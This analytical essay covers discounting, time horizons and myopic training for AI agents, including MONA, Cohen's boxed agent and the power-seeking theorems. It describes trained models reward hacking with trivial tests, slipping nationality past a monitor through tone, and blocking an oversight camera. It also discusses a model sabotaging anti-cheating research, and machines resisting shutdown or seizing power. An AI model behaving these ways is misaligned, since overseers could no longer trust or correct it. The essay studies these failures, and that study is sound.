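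The argument for safety is that the AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then the AI has received all the rewards it cares about, so any power it gained outside the room would come too late to help it. The AI still has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the time limit, since it loses reward if the episode ends early.

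The argument depends on what the AI believes. It might believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes this number. If nobody had tampered with the memory before, the past record would fit that belief as well as the true one. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the AI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world while the door is shut should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

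They prove that, with a strong enough penalty on memory, the AI will probably settle on models in which its actions can't affect its reward through the outside world. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. They found some indirect support for this assumption: successful learning programs tended to use more memory in larger environments. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes.

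Both results concern the long run, and the design needs far more computing power than anyone could build. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about how the AI would behave before it settled on safe models. The AI could also do harm without any ambition. If the operator asks for a factory design, the AI has a reason to make the design convincing to the operator but no reason to make sure the factory won't poison a river ten years later. Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI may deceive the operator, but think people could learn from such failures and try again, for example by asking it in the next episode for the best case against its own proposal. This seems too relaxed about advice whose effects people can't easily undo.

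Later work tries to make up for the agent's short horizon by using an overseer's foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to take actions that lead to high rewards later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. Part of that reward is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the future. An agent that poisons a river can therefore lose reward at once, even if the fish will die long after its horizon.

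The estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent plans in which an early step sets up a later reward in a way nobody intended. They show that an agent trained with MONA gains nothing by influencing its later rewards, though it still gains by influencing the overseer's opinion of its present action.

The MONA paper tested the method on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its bad code could then pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on a separate set of proper tests.

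In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, so a model that kept track of it could score higher. A monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to signal the nationality by describing the same finances in a warmer or cooler tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

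The third task shows the horizon's effect most directly. An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If it blocked the camera with one box, it could push in two and collect the reward twice. With good approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but there was still a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

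Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. In the loan task, they let a fixed copy of a model make the decision and used the outcome to score the rewriting step. The agent soon learned again to pass on nationality without the monitor noticing. So the overseer has to judge whether a plan looks good without waiting to see how it turns out.

The method's main drawback is that it also stops the agent from learning excellent plans, not just harmful ones, when the overseer fails to understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a mistake. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

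Under MONA, the overseer decides when an agent that might put off its goal should stop investing. If the overseer approves of building presses for thirty days and then making clips, the agent starts making clips on the thirty-first day. But if the overseer approves each morning of whatever leaves the best future open, the agent will keep putting off the clips, as the original paperclip machine did.

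Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from a trained model instead of an exact formula. In Google DeepMind's released results for the camera task, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the agent with exact approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low completion rate to too little training. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it is weak evidence about whether trained overseers are good enough.

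### Whether training produces the intended horizon

These designs set the horizon over which training rewards an agent, but the trained agent may care about a different stretch of time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive to plan ahead but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't. For example, a language model trained only to predict the next word can still write a coherent paragraph.

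Far-sighted approval might even teach an agent to be far-sighted. Suppose a company immediately rewards an agent for actions that seem likely to raise the company's profits over the next ten years. The agent could learn to seek the immediate reward, or it could learn to care about the long-term profits. If the overseer judges well, either goal would lead to high reward in training.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several goals that training might produce in this way. An AI might want reward for the current episode or for each separate action, or it might want developers to deploy it regardless of the reward it gets. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that AIs with different motives can behave almost identically in training but very differently afterwards. For instance, an AI that wants reward in later episodes has good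 reason to do well in the current one. In a separate post, Redwood Research considers an AI that would respond to a reward calculated long after the episode is over, so its horizon would extend beyond the end of the episode.

There is weak evidence on both sides. Alex Meinke cites as mild evidence an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat for reward also wanted to sabotage research on preventing such cheating, to make things easier for future instances of itself. Its concern therefore reached beyond its own run. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* thinks that an AI that wants reward would more likely than not behave in deployment much as it did in training, with wants that are limited in time, but asks for more experiments.

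More basically, the AI must be able to take account of a deadline it is given. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, still chose the larger sum about half the time in these cases. Its answer depended largely on the order of the two options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference.

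Of the 30 models tested, only the leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller models in this group did badly when the deadline was further away, which suggests they were following a crude rule. So the best current models can apply a deadline to a simple choice between two sums, but this doesn't show that they would keep to a deadline during months of work.

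Without a deadline, the same small model's preference stayed fairly stable when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Its attitude to time varied much more across different kinds of question. It generally discounted the future several times less steeply than people do, but it became more impatient when reasoning step by step, while a larger model became more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that designers should control time preference directly. They had some success with adding a signal to the model's internal activity, which more than tripled the odds of it favouring the long-term answer.

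Prompt wording can have a similar effect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A designer who relies on a trained-in horizon therefore risks a user lengthening it with a few sentences.

A short horizon does not guarantee results, even when the agent accepts it. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has AI agents run a simulated company and tells them to finish with as much cash as possible. In a 50-day version, a tenth of the usual length, every model still ended with less cash than it started with. These agents lost money because they were bad at running the company, not because they were putting anything off, and a deadline does not make an agent more competent.

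### Ending the agent or ending its concern

A finite lifespan can mean that an operator switches the machine off in year T, or that the machine's goal covers only what happens up to year T. The machine would make the same plan in both cases only if it could not affect what happens after T.

Suppose a machine values clips no matter who makes them or when, and its operator will switch it off in year 100. With growth of 5%, running until year 101 would let it make about 5% more clips, and running until year 110 would let it make 65% more. So it has a strong reason to prevent the shutdown. It could also build a successor and leave it the machinery. If it expects the successor to pursue the same goal, it has no reason to start making clips in year 80, because its goal still has no end date. Switching the machine off may therefore not end the delay.

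The wasp colony is in this position. It dies in autumn, but it counts as a success only if its new queens survive the winter and start colonies in spring. It spends the end of its life producing those queens, since nothing else it makes will last.

A machine whose goal ends in year 100 gains nothing by running in year 101, so it has no reason to resist being switched off in year 100 or to build a successor. It does have a reason to resist being switched off earlier, because in year 79 it has only invested, and stopping it then would leave it with no clips. A machine with a ten-year life is easier to stop early, because it produces clips from the start and has made 90% of them after nine years.

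If the machine's concern ends at year 100 but it stays switched on, every action from then on is as good as any other by its own standard, so its goal can't be used to predict what it will do with 54,600 tonnes of machinery. A careful designer would want the machine to be switched off on the same date that its concern ends. Lattimore and Hutter similarly combine the two when they explain that an agent might discount at a constant rate because it has the same chance of dying at every step and does not care what happens after its death.

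## Exponential discounting

A machine with a 100-year lifetime gives full weight to a tonne of paperclips made in year 99 and none to a tonne made in year 101. Exponential discounting avoids this cutoff by giving a payoff t steps away the weight γ^t, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The hope is that delay always makes a payoff worth less to the agent, while harm in the far future still carries some weight.

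An agent may discount exponentially because it might not survive to collect later payoffs. If γ is its chance of surviving each step, its average life is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. This is also its effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead payoffs still matter to it. Hutter gives a related reason for discounting. Operators rarely know how long they will run an agent, because that depends partly on how good its results are, so they don't want it to delay good results much for a marginal improvement.

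### How long a discounting agent waits

When acting at step t pays (t + 1)/(t + 2), an agent with a two-step moving horizon never acts. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent that discounts exponentially does act in the same situation. It values acting at step t at γ^t × (t + 1)/(t + 2), so waiting one more step is better if

γ × (t + 2)/(t + 3) > (t + 1)/(t + 2)

which simplifies to

(t + 2)² < 1/(1 − γ)

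If γ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is 4 at step 0, 9 at step 1 and 16 at step 2, so the agent acts at step 2 for a payoff of 0.75. If γ is 0.99, the two sides are equal at step 8, so acting at step 8 or step 9 is equally good. If γ is 0.999, the agent acts at step 30 for a payoff of about 0.97.

The agent also sticks to its plan. With γ = 0.9, it gives a reward at step 3 nine-tenths of the weight of an equal reward at step 2, whether it compares them at step 0 or at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small departures from this pattern, such as rounding errors in the weights, cause only a small loss by the agent's original standard.

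### When payoffs outgrow the discount

The payoffs in that example never exceed 1. If payoffs instead grow without limit, by a factor G at each step, each step of waiting multiplies their discounted value by Gγ. The agent waits forever if Gγ is above 1 and acts at once if it is below 1. With growth of 2% a step, an agent with γ = 0.99 never acts (1.02 × 0.99 ≈ 1.01), while an agent with γ = 0.97 acts immediately (1.02 × 0.97 ≈ 0.99).

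| γ | Effective horizon | Step at which it acts for (t + 1)/(t + 2) | Growth per step above which it waits forever | Weight of a loss 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 11% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8 or 9 | 1% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.1% | 90% |

No single γ below 1 prevents endless waiting in every environment, because payoffs could always grow by a factor of more than 1/γ per step. Suppose a designer chooses γ = 0.98 for a machine that grows by 1% a step, and the machine produces at once, as intended. If it later finds a way to grow by 3% a step, Gγ rises to just above 1, and the machine stops producing and invests instead.

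The designer could guard against unexpected growth by choosing γ = 0.5, so that the machine would wait only if the payoff more than doubled at each step. But the machine would then also reject a lot of sensible investments, such as giving up 1 unit now for 1.9 units at the next step.

### Scoring a state by what comes next

Many learning systems score a state by the reward it brings plus the discounted score of the state that follows. Casper warns that an agent using such scores in a world with no last step is prone to pursue rewards that never arrive. The worry is understandable, because each state's score depends on the score of a later state.

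Write V(s) for the score of state s, and suppose that the scores are correct, so that each equals what the best policy would collect from that state. The agent always takes the action with the highest reward plus discounted next score. After n steps, its starting score breaks down into

V(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1)rₙ₋₁ + γ^n V(sₙ)

The last term is the part of the score the agent has not yet collected. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no correct score can exceed 10, so after 100 steps this term is at most 0.0003. The agent therefore collects the value its scores predict, or does so on average if outcomes are uncertain. In Dubins and Savage's terms, any thrifty policy is also equalizing under these conditions, so an agent that never gives up attainable value can't end up with nothing.

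The argument fails for the bounded button if the agent doesn't discount, because the uncollected part stays at 1 however many steps the agent waits. It also fails if payoffs grow faster than the discount shrinks them. Casper's warning is right about those two cases but too broad as a warning about this way of scoring states.

Incorrect scores can still mislead a discounting agent. If a button is broken and never gives a reward, scores of 0 at every step satisfy the rule, but so do scores of 1, 1.11, 1.23 and so on, since each is nine-tenths of the next. An agent with these rising scores would expect a reward that never comes. If no reward is above 1, correct scores can't exceed 10, so a designer can cap the scores at 10. This rules out the rising scores, which pass 10 at step 22. Without discounting, a score of 1 at every step also satisfies the rule, and no cap above 1 rules it out.

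Discounting can also help an agent learn to correct an overestimate. Suppose a working button gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses it, γ is 0.99, and the agent wrongly estimates the value of its situation at 1.02. Waiting seems to be worth 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, so it waits. It receives no reward and lowers its estimate to 1.01. Waiting now seems to be worth slightly less than 1, so it presses the button. With γ = 1, the same update would leave the estimate at 1.02 and the agent would keep waiting.

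### An arbitrary time scale

Hutter objects to discounting for a different reason. He wanted a general theory of intelligence with no arbitrary numbers, and γ introduces one, the time scale 1/(1 − γ). He notes that every form of discounting introduces some time scale. Letting γ approach 1 doesn't solve this, because it brings back the problems of not discounting.

Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter illustrates those problems with an agent that can earn holidays. A run of s working days entitles it to s² days off, and it gets a reward of 1 for each day off and nothing for each day of work. If it will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off. If it will live for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and take 10,000 off. The longer its life, the longer it works before its first holiday, and with no end date it works forever and never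 takes a day off.

With exponential discounting, the agent alternates between work and holidays, and its best plan depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.99, the best plan is to work for 11 days and take 121 off. If γ is 0.999, the best plan is to work for 35 days and take 1,225 off. Nothing about the work or the holidays makes one of these plans right and the other wrong.

Hutter also considers scoring the agent by its average reward per day, which avoids choosing a time scale. But no finite period affects an average over endless time, so the agent could waste its first million days without lowering its score. He is undecided about whether the choice of horizon matters much in practice, provided it is long enough.

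His objection is serious for a theory meant to cover every possible agent. It matters less to the owner of a paperclip factory, who probably knows roughly how soon the clips are needed.

### How much later harm still counts

Even mild discounting gives losses in the distant future very little weight. At 1% a year, a loss in 100 years counts for 37% of its size, and a loss in 1,000 years for about 0.004%. An agent discounting at this rate would give up 20,000 tonnes of paperclips in 1,000 years to make one more tonne today.

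Over shorter periods, exponential discounting works better than a fixed lifetime. Suppose a machine can make one extra tonne of clips now but will lose ten tonnes in fifteen years if it does. It will refuse if its yearly γ is above about 0.86, whenever the choice comes up, because it always gives the later loss the same weight relative to the gain. A machine with a fixed lifetime would accept in its last fifteen years, because the loss would come after its deadline.

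If the machine's metal also grows by 5% a year, it will start making clips at once only if γ is below about 0.95. A value of 0.9 therefore meets both requirements. But with any γ low enough to make this machine start at once, a loss in 100 years counts for less than 0.8% as much as the same loss today.

Living resources show the conflict most clearly. Suppose the fish in a bay increase by 2% a year however many there are. For a fishing company with a yearly γ of 0.97, a tonne of fish left in the water for a year is worth about 0.99 tonnes caught today, so the company catches them all immediately. With γ = 0.99, it would leave them to breed forever. The same condition, whether Gγ is above or below 1, decides whether the paperclip machine waits. If presses and fish grow at the same rate, any discount steep enough to make the machine produce clips would also make the company catch all the fish.

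In a real bay, fish usually multiply faster when there are fewer of them. The company would therefore reduce the stock until its growth rate matched the discount rate, and could then take a steady catch. This is less destructive, but a higher discount rate still leaves fewer fish.

### Should impatience be part of the goal?

In an online debate, one side argued that discounting can be part of what an agent values. The other side thought that a designer should leave discounting out of the goal and let the agent work out how much to discount based on its circumstances, such as its risk of dying.

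The side that defended discounting as a value gave the example of a man who plays Go in a coffee shop forever. He gains 1 unit for each win and loses 1 for each defeat. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of the time, for an average of 0.4 units an hour. If he plays quickly, a game takes twenty minutes and he wins 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6 units an hour. Both styles have an infinite expected total, but he can compare the hourly rates and choose to play quickly.

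Comparing rates no longer helps when the local professional offers him lessons. He would give up 50 units and a week of play for a week of lessons, which would turn 1% of his losses into wins from then on. What he gives up is finite and the benefit never ends, so he should take the lessons. The same is true every week after that, so he never plays again.

Discounting gives the player a reason to stop taking lessons. Suppose he can play 120 quick games in a 40-hour week and earn 24 units. His first week of lessons costs 74 units in all and brings in an extra 0.96 units a week. If he discounts by 5% a year, lessons are worthwhile for 183 weeks. By then he loses only about 6% of his games, and he should switch to playing. A 5% chance of dying each year has exactly the same effect, as both sides accepted.

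The other side argued that this makes a discount in the goal unnecessary. How far ahead an agent should plan depends on its chance of dying, how well it can predict events and how much it can influence them, and all of these change. A machine that repairs itself and doesn't age has less reason to discount than a person, and its remaining risks will vary over time. A fixed discount in its goal could not adjust to these changes.

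A designer could also count the same risk twice. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, and its designer builds in γ = 0.99 to allow for that. The machine also takes the risk into account when it plans, so the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Its effective horizon is then about 50 steps instead of 100. If the risk of breakdown later disappears, the built-in γ still discounts the future by 1% a step.

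The defender of discounting agreed that risks like this don't belong in the goal, particularly when the agent's own choices affect its chance of dying. But the defender added that an agent might also simply care less about later events. On this view, the question of how much an agent cares about the future comes before any question of how it should act. The critic accepted that agents can value whatever they like, but worried that an agent with such values would sacrifice too much of the future for the present.

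They also disagreed about how to tell the two kinds of discounting apart. The critic suggested checking whether an agent becomes more patient when its life becomes safer, since its earlier impatience would then have been a response to danger. The other side replied that this would show only that the agent responds sensibly to risk, and that some of its impatience could still be part of its values.

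The critic also pointed out that a chess program with little computing time examines only the next few moves, so it acts as if later ones didn't matter. The defender answered that an agent short of computing power can make a rougher estimate of the whole future instead of ignoring most of it. A student who ignored everything after graduation, for example, would judge school only by how pleasant it was and never see a reason to go.

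The defender then asked whether uncertainty about the Go player's skill would work like a discount. It does, though the defender, who had not done the calculation, suspected that it would not justify discounting. About twice a year, a small stroke turns 5% of the player's wins into losses, and about once a year, a flash of insight turns 10% of his losses into wins. Each of these events shrinks the difference that an earlier lesson made to his chance of winning, so after a year the difference is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 81%, of what it was. The first week of lessons therefore brings in about 240 units in total instead of an infinite number, even though he never dies and doesn't discount.

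This supports the critic's view that an agent's circumstances can have much of the same effect as a discount. Lattimore and Hutter similarly note that their model doesn't need an explicit discount, because the environment can include both the risks of delay and a preference for early rewards, and can represent more complex preferences than a discount can. But they also see an advantage in an explicit discount, because it gives whoever controls the agent a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

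The critic seems right that a designer shouldn't use a discount to stand in for risks the agent can estimate itself. But an agent that really is safe, and whose lessons never lose their value, will keep taking lessons forever unless its goal gives it some other reason to stop. To prevent this, the designer has to change the goal, whether by adding a discount or by giving extra wins less value.

### Discounting and the pursuit of power

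The Go player's lessons are harmless preparation. The greater worry about AI is that an agent with almost any goal would prepare by gathering power and resources, though discounting might make this less attractive. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. It defines a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals and adjusted to stay finite as γ approaches 1.

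In one of their examples, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two states. The agent can stay in either state in the right-hand room, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after a single step. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5 and the right-hand room 0.67, whatever γ is. The left-hand room also has a power of 0.67 when γ is 0, because having to leave a state makes no difference to an agent that looks only one step ahead, but its power falls to 0.58 when γ is 1.

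Turner and colleagues prove that going to the right-hand room is optimal for at least as many goals as going to the left. They count goals by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of reassigning those rewards to the states. The result holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but it requires the options on one side to contain an exact copy of the options on the other, a symmetry that few realistic environments have.

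Turner and colleagues' results cover many more environments when γ is 1 and the agent maximises its average reward. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who stays alive can reach and remain in thousands of situations, while a player who dies can reach only one. Staying alive is therefore better under most ways of assigning rewards. They also show that power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gains power when γ is 1 also gains power when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether an action that is optimal when γ is 1 also remains optimal when γ is close enough to 1.

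A simple example shows how much discounting can weaken the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can shut down at once or walk along a corridor for d steps and then settle forever in the best of N rooms. If every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the chance that shutting down is best is

(1 − γ^d)/2 + γ^d/(N + 1)

With a thousand rooms at the end of a ten-step corridor, that chance is 0.1% when γ is 1, 5% when γ is 0.99 and 33% when γ is 0.9. A steep discount makes the choice of rooms matter less because the agent must first spend ten steps in the corridor. Options are worth less to a discounting agent the longer they take to reach.

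*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyzes the two extremes. If γ is 0, each action has only one possible result, and rewards are independent and random, then the action that gains the most power leads to the state with the most immediate successors. If γ is 1 and the agent can stay where it is, no action gains more power than staying, because the agent can still reach everything it could reach before and delay doesn't reduce the value of later rewards. The same was true of the robot that kept walking round its maze.

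None of these results shows that an agent would gather power forever without using it. Rewards in these models are bounded, so an agent with γ below 1 may spend some time reaching a better position, but it then collects its reward.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that they offer no extended argument for this conjecture. Their theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent could value its options without valuing them enough to disempower humanity, and disempowering humanity might close off some options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

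Thorstad also challenges the method of counting goals. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that for most goals the best policy is to enter Dreamland and never leave, whatever γ is. If that is right, there is an easy way to make an agent harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

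This is a strong objection to making predictions from the number of states alone, and it applies equally to the thousand rooms at the end of the corridor. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the goal it has, so it matters little what most rearrangements of that goal would favour. An earlier version of his critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), argues that the theorems also leave out designers' efforts to choose good goals. But these objections don't affect the simpler points that resources help with most goals and that an agent has more reason to gather them if it loses little by waiting.

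*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited claim. It argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that no measure of power in this sense can rank every pair of options. In many situations, the claim therefore doesn't predict what an agent will do. It is more informative when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

Discounting may not deter an agent from taking such a chance. Suppose an agent can give up all its output for 20 years to multiply its output forever afterwards. With a yearly γ of 0.9, this is worthwhile if output rises more than about eightfold, and an agent that gained control of a whole planet's resources could presumably do much better. If the project took 100 years, output would have to rise more than 37,000-fold. Exponential discounting is therefore a much better safeguard against slow accumulation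 than against a quick seizure of power.

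## Hyperbolic discounting and plans that are never carried out

An exponential discounter applies the same rate to next week and to the next thousand years, so a rate steep enough to make it act soon leaves almost no weight on distant harm. Hyperbolic discounting looks like a way around this, because it is steep over short delays and gentle over long ones. It gives a payoff d steps away the weight

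1/(1 + κd)

where κ (kappa) sets how fast the weight falls at first. With κ = 0.01 and steps of a year, a loss next year counts for 99% of its size, as it does for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99. A loss in 1,000 years counts for 9%, compared with 0.004% for the exponential discounter.

The formula also fits a common pattern in human choices. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. With κ = 1 and steps of a day, $110 in 31 days counts as 110/32, or $3.44, and $100 in 30 days counts as 100/31, or $3.23. Thirty days later, the $100 counts in full and the $110 counts as only $55. The preference reverses when the $100 is nine days away, though the sums and dates haven't changed. An exponential discounter compares $100 with 110γ on every day, so its preference never reverses.

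### A repair that is always nine days away

Suppose a machine needs a repair that costs it 1 unit whenever it does it. Each day of delay costs a further 0.1 units, due the next day. If the machine discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1, doing the repair today counts as a cost of 1 and doing it tomorrow counts as 1.1/2, or 0.55. A plan to do it in n days counts as

1/(n + 1) + 0.1 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1))

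This falls to 0.29 at nine days, stays the same at ten, and then rises. The machine therefore plans to do the repair in nine or ten days. The next morning the calculation is the same, so it again plans the repair for nine or ten days later, and it never does it. After 100 days it has lost 10 units by putting off a repair that would have used 1.

An exponential discounter compares a cost of 1 for doing the repair today with a discounted cost of 1.1γ for doing it tomorrow, so it does the repair at once if γ is above about 0.91. If γ is lower, it never does the repair, but it never planned to. In *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, Christensen and Murooka (2019) say that an agent delays when it puts off a task as planned, and procrastinates when it is less likely to do the task than it planned. By these definitions, the exponential discounter with the lower γ delays and the hyperbolic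 discounter procrastinates.

The hyperbolic machine also does badly by its own standard. If it never does the repair, its discounted penalties add up to 0.1 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows without limit. Each morning it therefore ranks never doing the repair below every other plan, yet it never does the repair. The sum grows so slowly, though, that the penalties take about 92 years to outweigh the cost of doing the repair today.

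A smaller κ helps only with some tasks, because the machine still puts off any repair whose daily penalty is less than κ times the cost of doing it. An exponential discounter with γ = 1/(1 + κ) would leave the same repairs undone. For these tasks, the hyperbolic machine's milder discounting of the distant future changes its plans but not its actions.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't stop endless investment either. Suppose a tonne of metal grows by 1% a day and κ is 1. Paperclips made from it within the first 651 days are worth less to the machine than a tonne of paperclips today, but after that they are worth more, and their discounted value grows without limit the longer the machine waits. The same happens at any steady growth rate, because exponential growth eventually increases the value faster than hyperbolic discounting reduces it.

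Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated the same kind of procrastination. Their agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or spend six steps earning a reward of 1,000. In one run with hyperbolic discounting, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one. It kept postponing the large reward for all 200 steps and collected 792 units out of a possible 33,000.

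Of the eleven values of κ tested, only κ = 1.8 made the agent depart from its plans, and that result is hard to reconcile with the discounting formula. At this value, going for the large reward at once is worth 1,000/10 = 100, and taking one small reward first is worth about 89, so an exact planner would have gone straight for the large reward. The agent used an approximate search, so the run illustrates the pattern but is poor evidence about when it occurs.

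### When a plan stays the best plan

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when its discount weights at every later date are proportional to its original ones. Multiplying all the remaining weights by the same number changes every plan's value in the same proportion, so the best plan stays the best.

If the weights change in any other way, the agent will reverse its preference in some choice. With κ = 1, the weights on days 30 and 31 are 1/31 and 1/32 at the start, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day if the later payoff is at least 3.2% larger. On day 30 the weights are 1 and 1/2, so it will wait only if the later payoff is at least twice as large. If the later payoff is between 3.2% and 100% larger, the agent will therefore plan to wait but take the earlier payoff when day 30 arrives.

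The economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that an agent whose weights depend only on the length of the delay is time-consistent only if it discounts exponentially. This narrower result follows from the general theorem. Each passing day brings every payoff one day closer and gives it the weight of a delay one day shorter. This rescales all the weights equally only if each weight is the same multiple of the one before it, which makes the weights 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on.

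Hyperbolic weights have a second defect: their sum is infinite. With κ = 1 they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. The agent therefore can't rank steady rewards by their totals, and neither can an agent that doesn't discount. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising 1 + κd to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite, but the agent is still time-inconsistent. Even with a power of 2, the machine plans every morning to do the repair in 20 days.

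### Agents that foresee their reversals

So far the machine has assumed each morning that it will follow its plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the example of a gym to show what changes if an agent knows it won't. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that gives 30. With κ = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

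They distinguish three kinds of agent. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home, so it loses 1. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership and gets 0. A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership, exercises and gets 1. With exponential discounting, all three do the same thing.

From 1999 onwards, the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin studied naive agents, which they assumed never learn about their own inconsistency. Christensen and Murooka asked whether an agent would learn if it could. In their model, an agent is unsure whether it is time-consistent and can find out for certain by devoting one period to it. They show that a time-inconsistent agent may put this off forever, and so never finish its task, even if finding out has no drawback except the period it takes. The agent expects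 that it will probably find out and finish later anyway, and it prefers later to now.

The result depends on the agent having to set time aside to learn. Christensen and Murooka assume that it doesn't learn just by noticing its own record. This assumption may be reasonable for people, who easily explain away last week's delay. A machine that logs its plans could notice after a few weeks that it has planned the same repair every morning, unless its designer built it to ignore the log.

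### Later selves as players in a game

Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that knows how its discount weights will change. They treat it as a series of players, one for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step and judges the outcome by its own weights. The agent's policy is an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing its action, given what the later players will do.

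Each day's player will do the repair only if the next player willing to do it is too far away. With κ = 0.2, leaving the repair to a player 22 days away counts as a cost of 0.99, and leaving it to one 23 days away counts as slightly more than 1. In equilibrium, one player in every 23 is therefore willing to do the repair, and the others wait for that player. The first willing player can be on any day from 0 to 22.

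| κ per day | What the naive machine plans each morning | When the naive machine does the repair | Latest the sophisticated machine does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | to do it today | day 0 | day 0 |
| 0.2 | to do it in 5 or 6 days | never | day 22 |
| 0.5 | to do it in 8 or 9 days | never | day 360 |
| 1 | to do it in 9 or 10 days | never | after about 92 years |

Foresight therefore guarantees that the machine eventually does the repair, but with κ = 1 the guarantee is almost useless, because each player would rather wait decades for a later one to do the repair than do it itself.

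Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists under the conditions they use to show that a best policy exists. They first cut the game off after a fixed number of steps, with no rewards afterwards. They can then find the last player's best action, use it to find the best action for the player before, and so on back to the start. As the cutoff moves later, some sequence of these solutions converges to a policy for the endless game. No player can gain by deviating from that policy, because rewards late enough hardly matter. The repair falls outside their conditions, since its penalties can add up to infinity, but it still has equilibria.

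Lattimore and Hutter return to the agent with a two-step moving horizon that never acts, because the payoff is always higher at the next step. If this agent foresees its own choices, it has two equilibria. In one, the odd-numbered players are willing to act, so the first player acts at once and gets 1/2. In the other, the even-numbered players are willing to act, so the first player waits and the second gets 2/3. The first player prefers to wait, but waiting is better only if the second player doesn't expect the third to act. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give agents time-consistent preferences.

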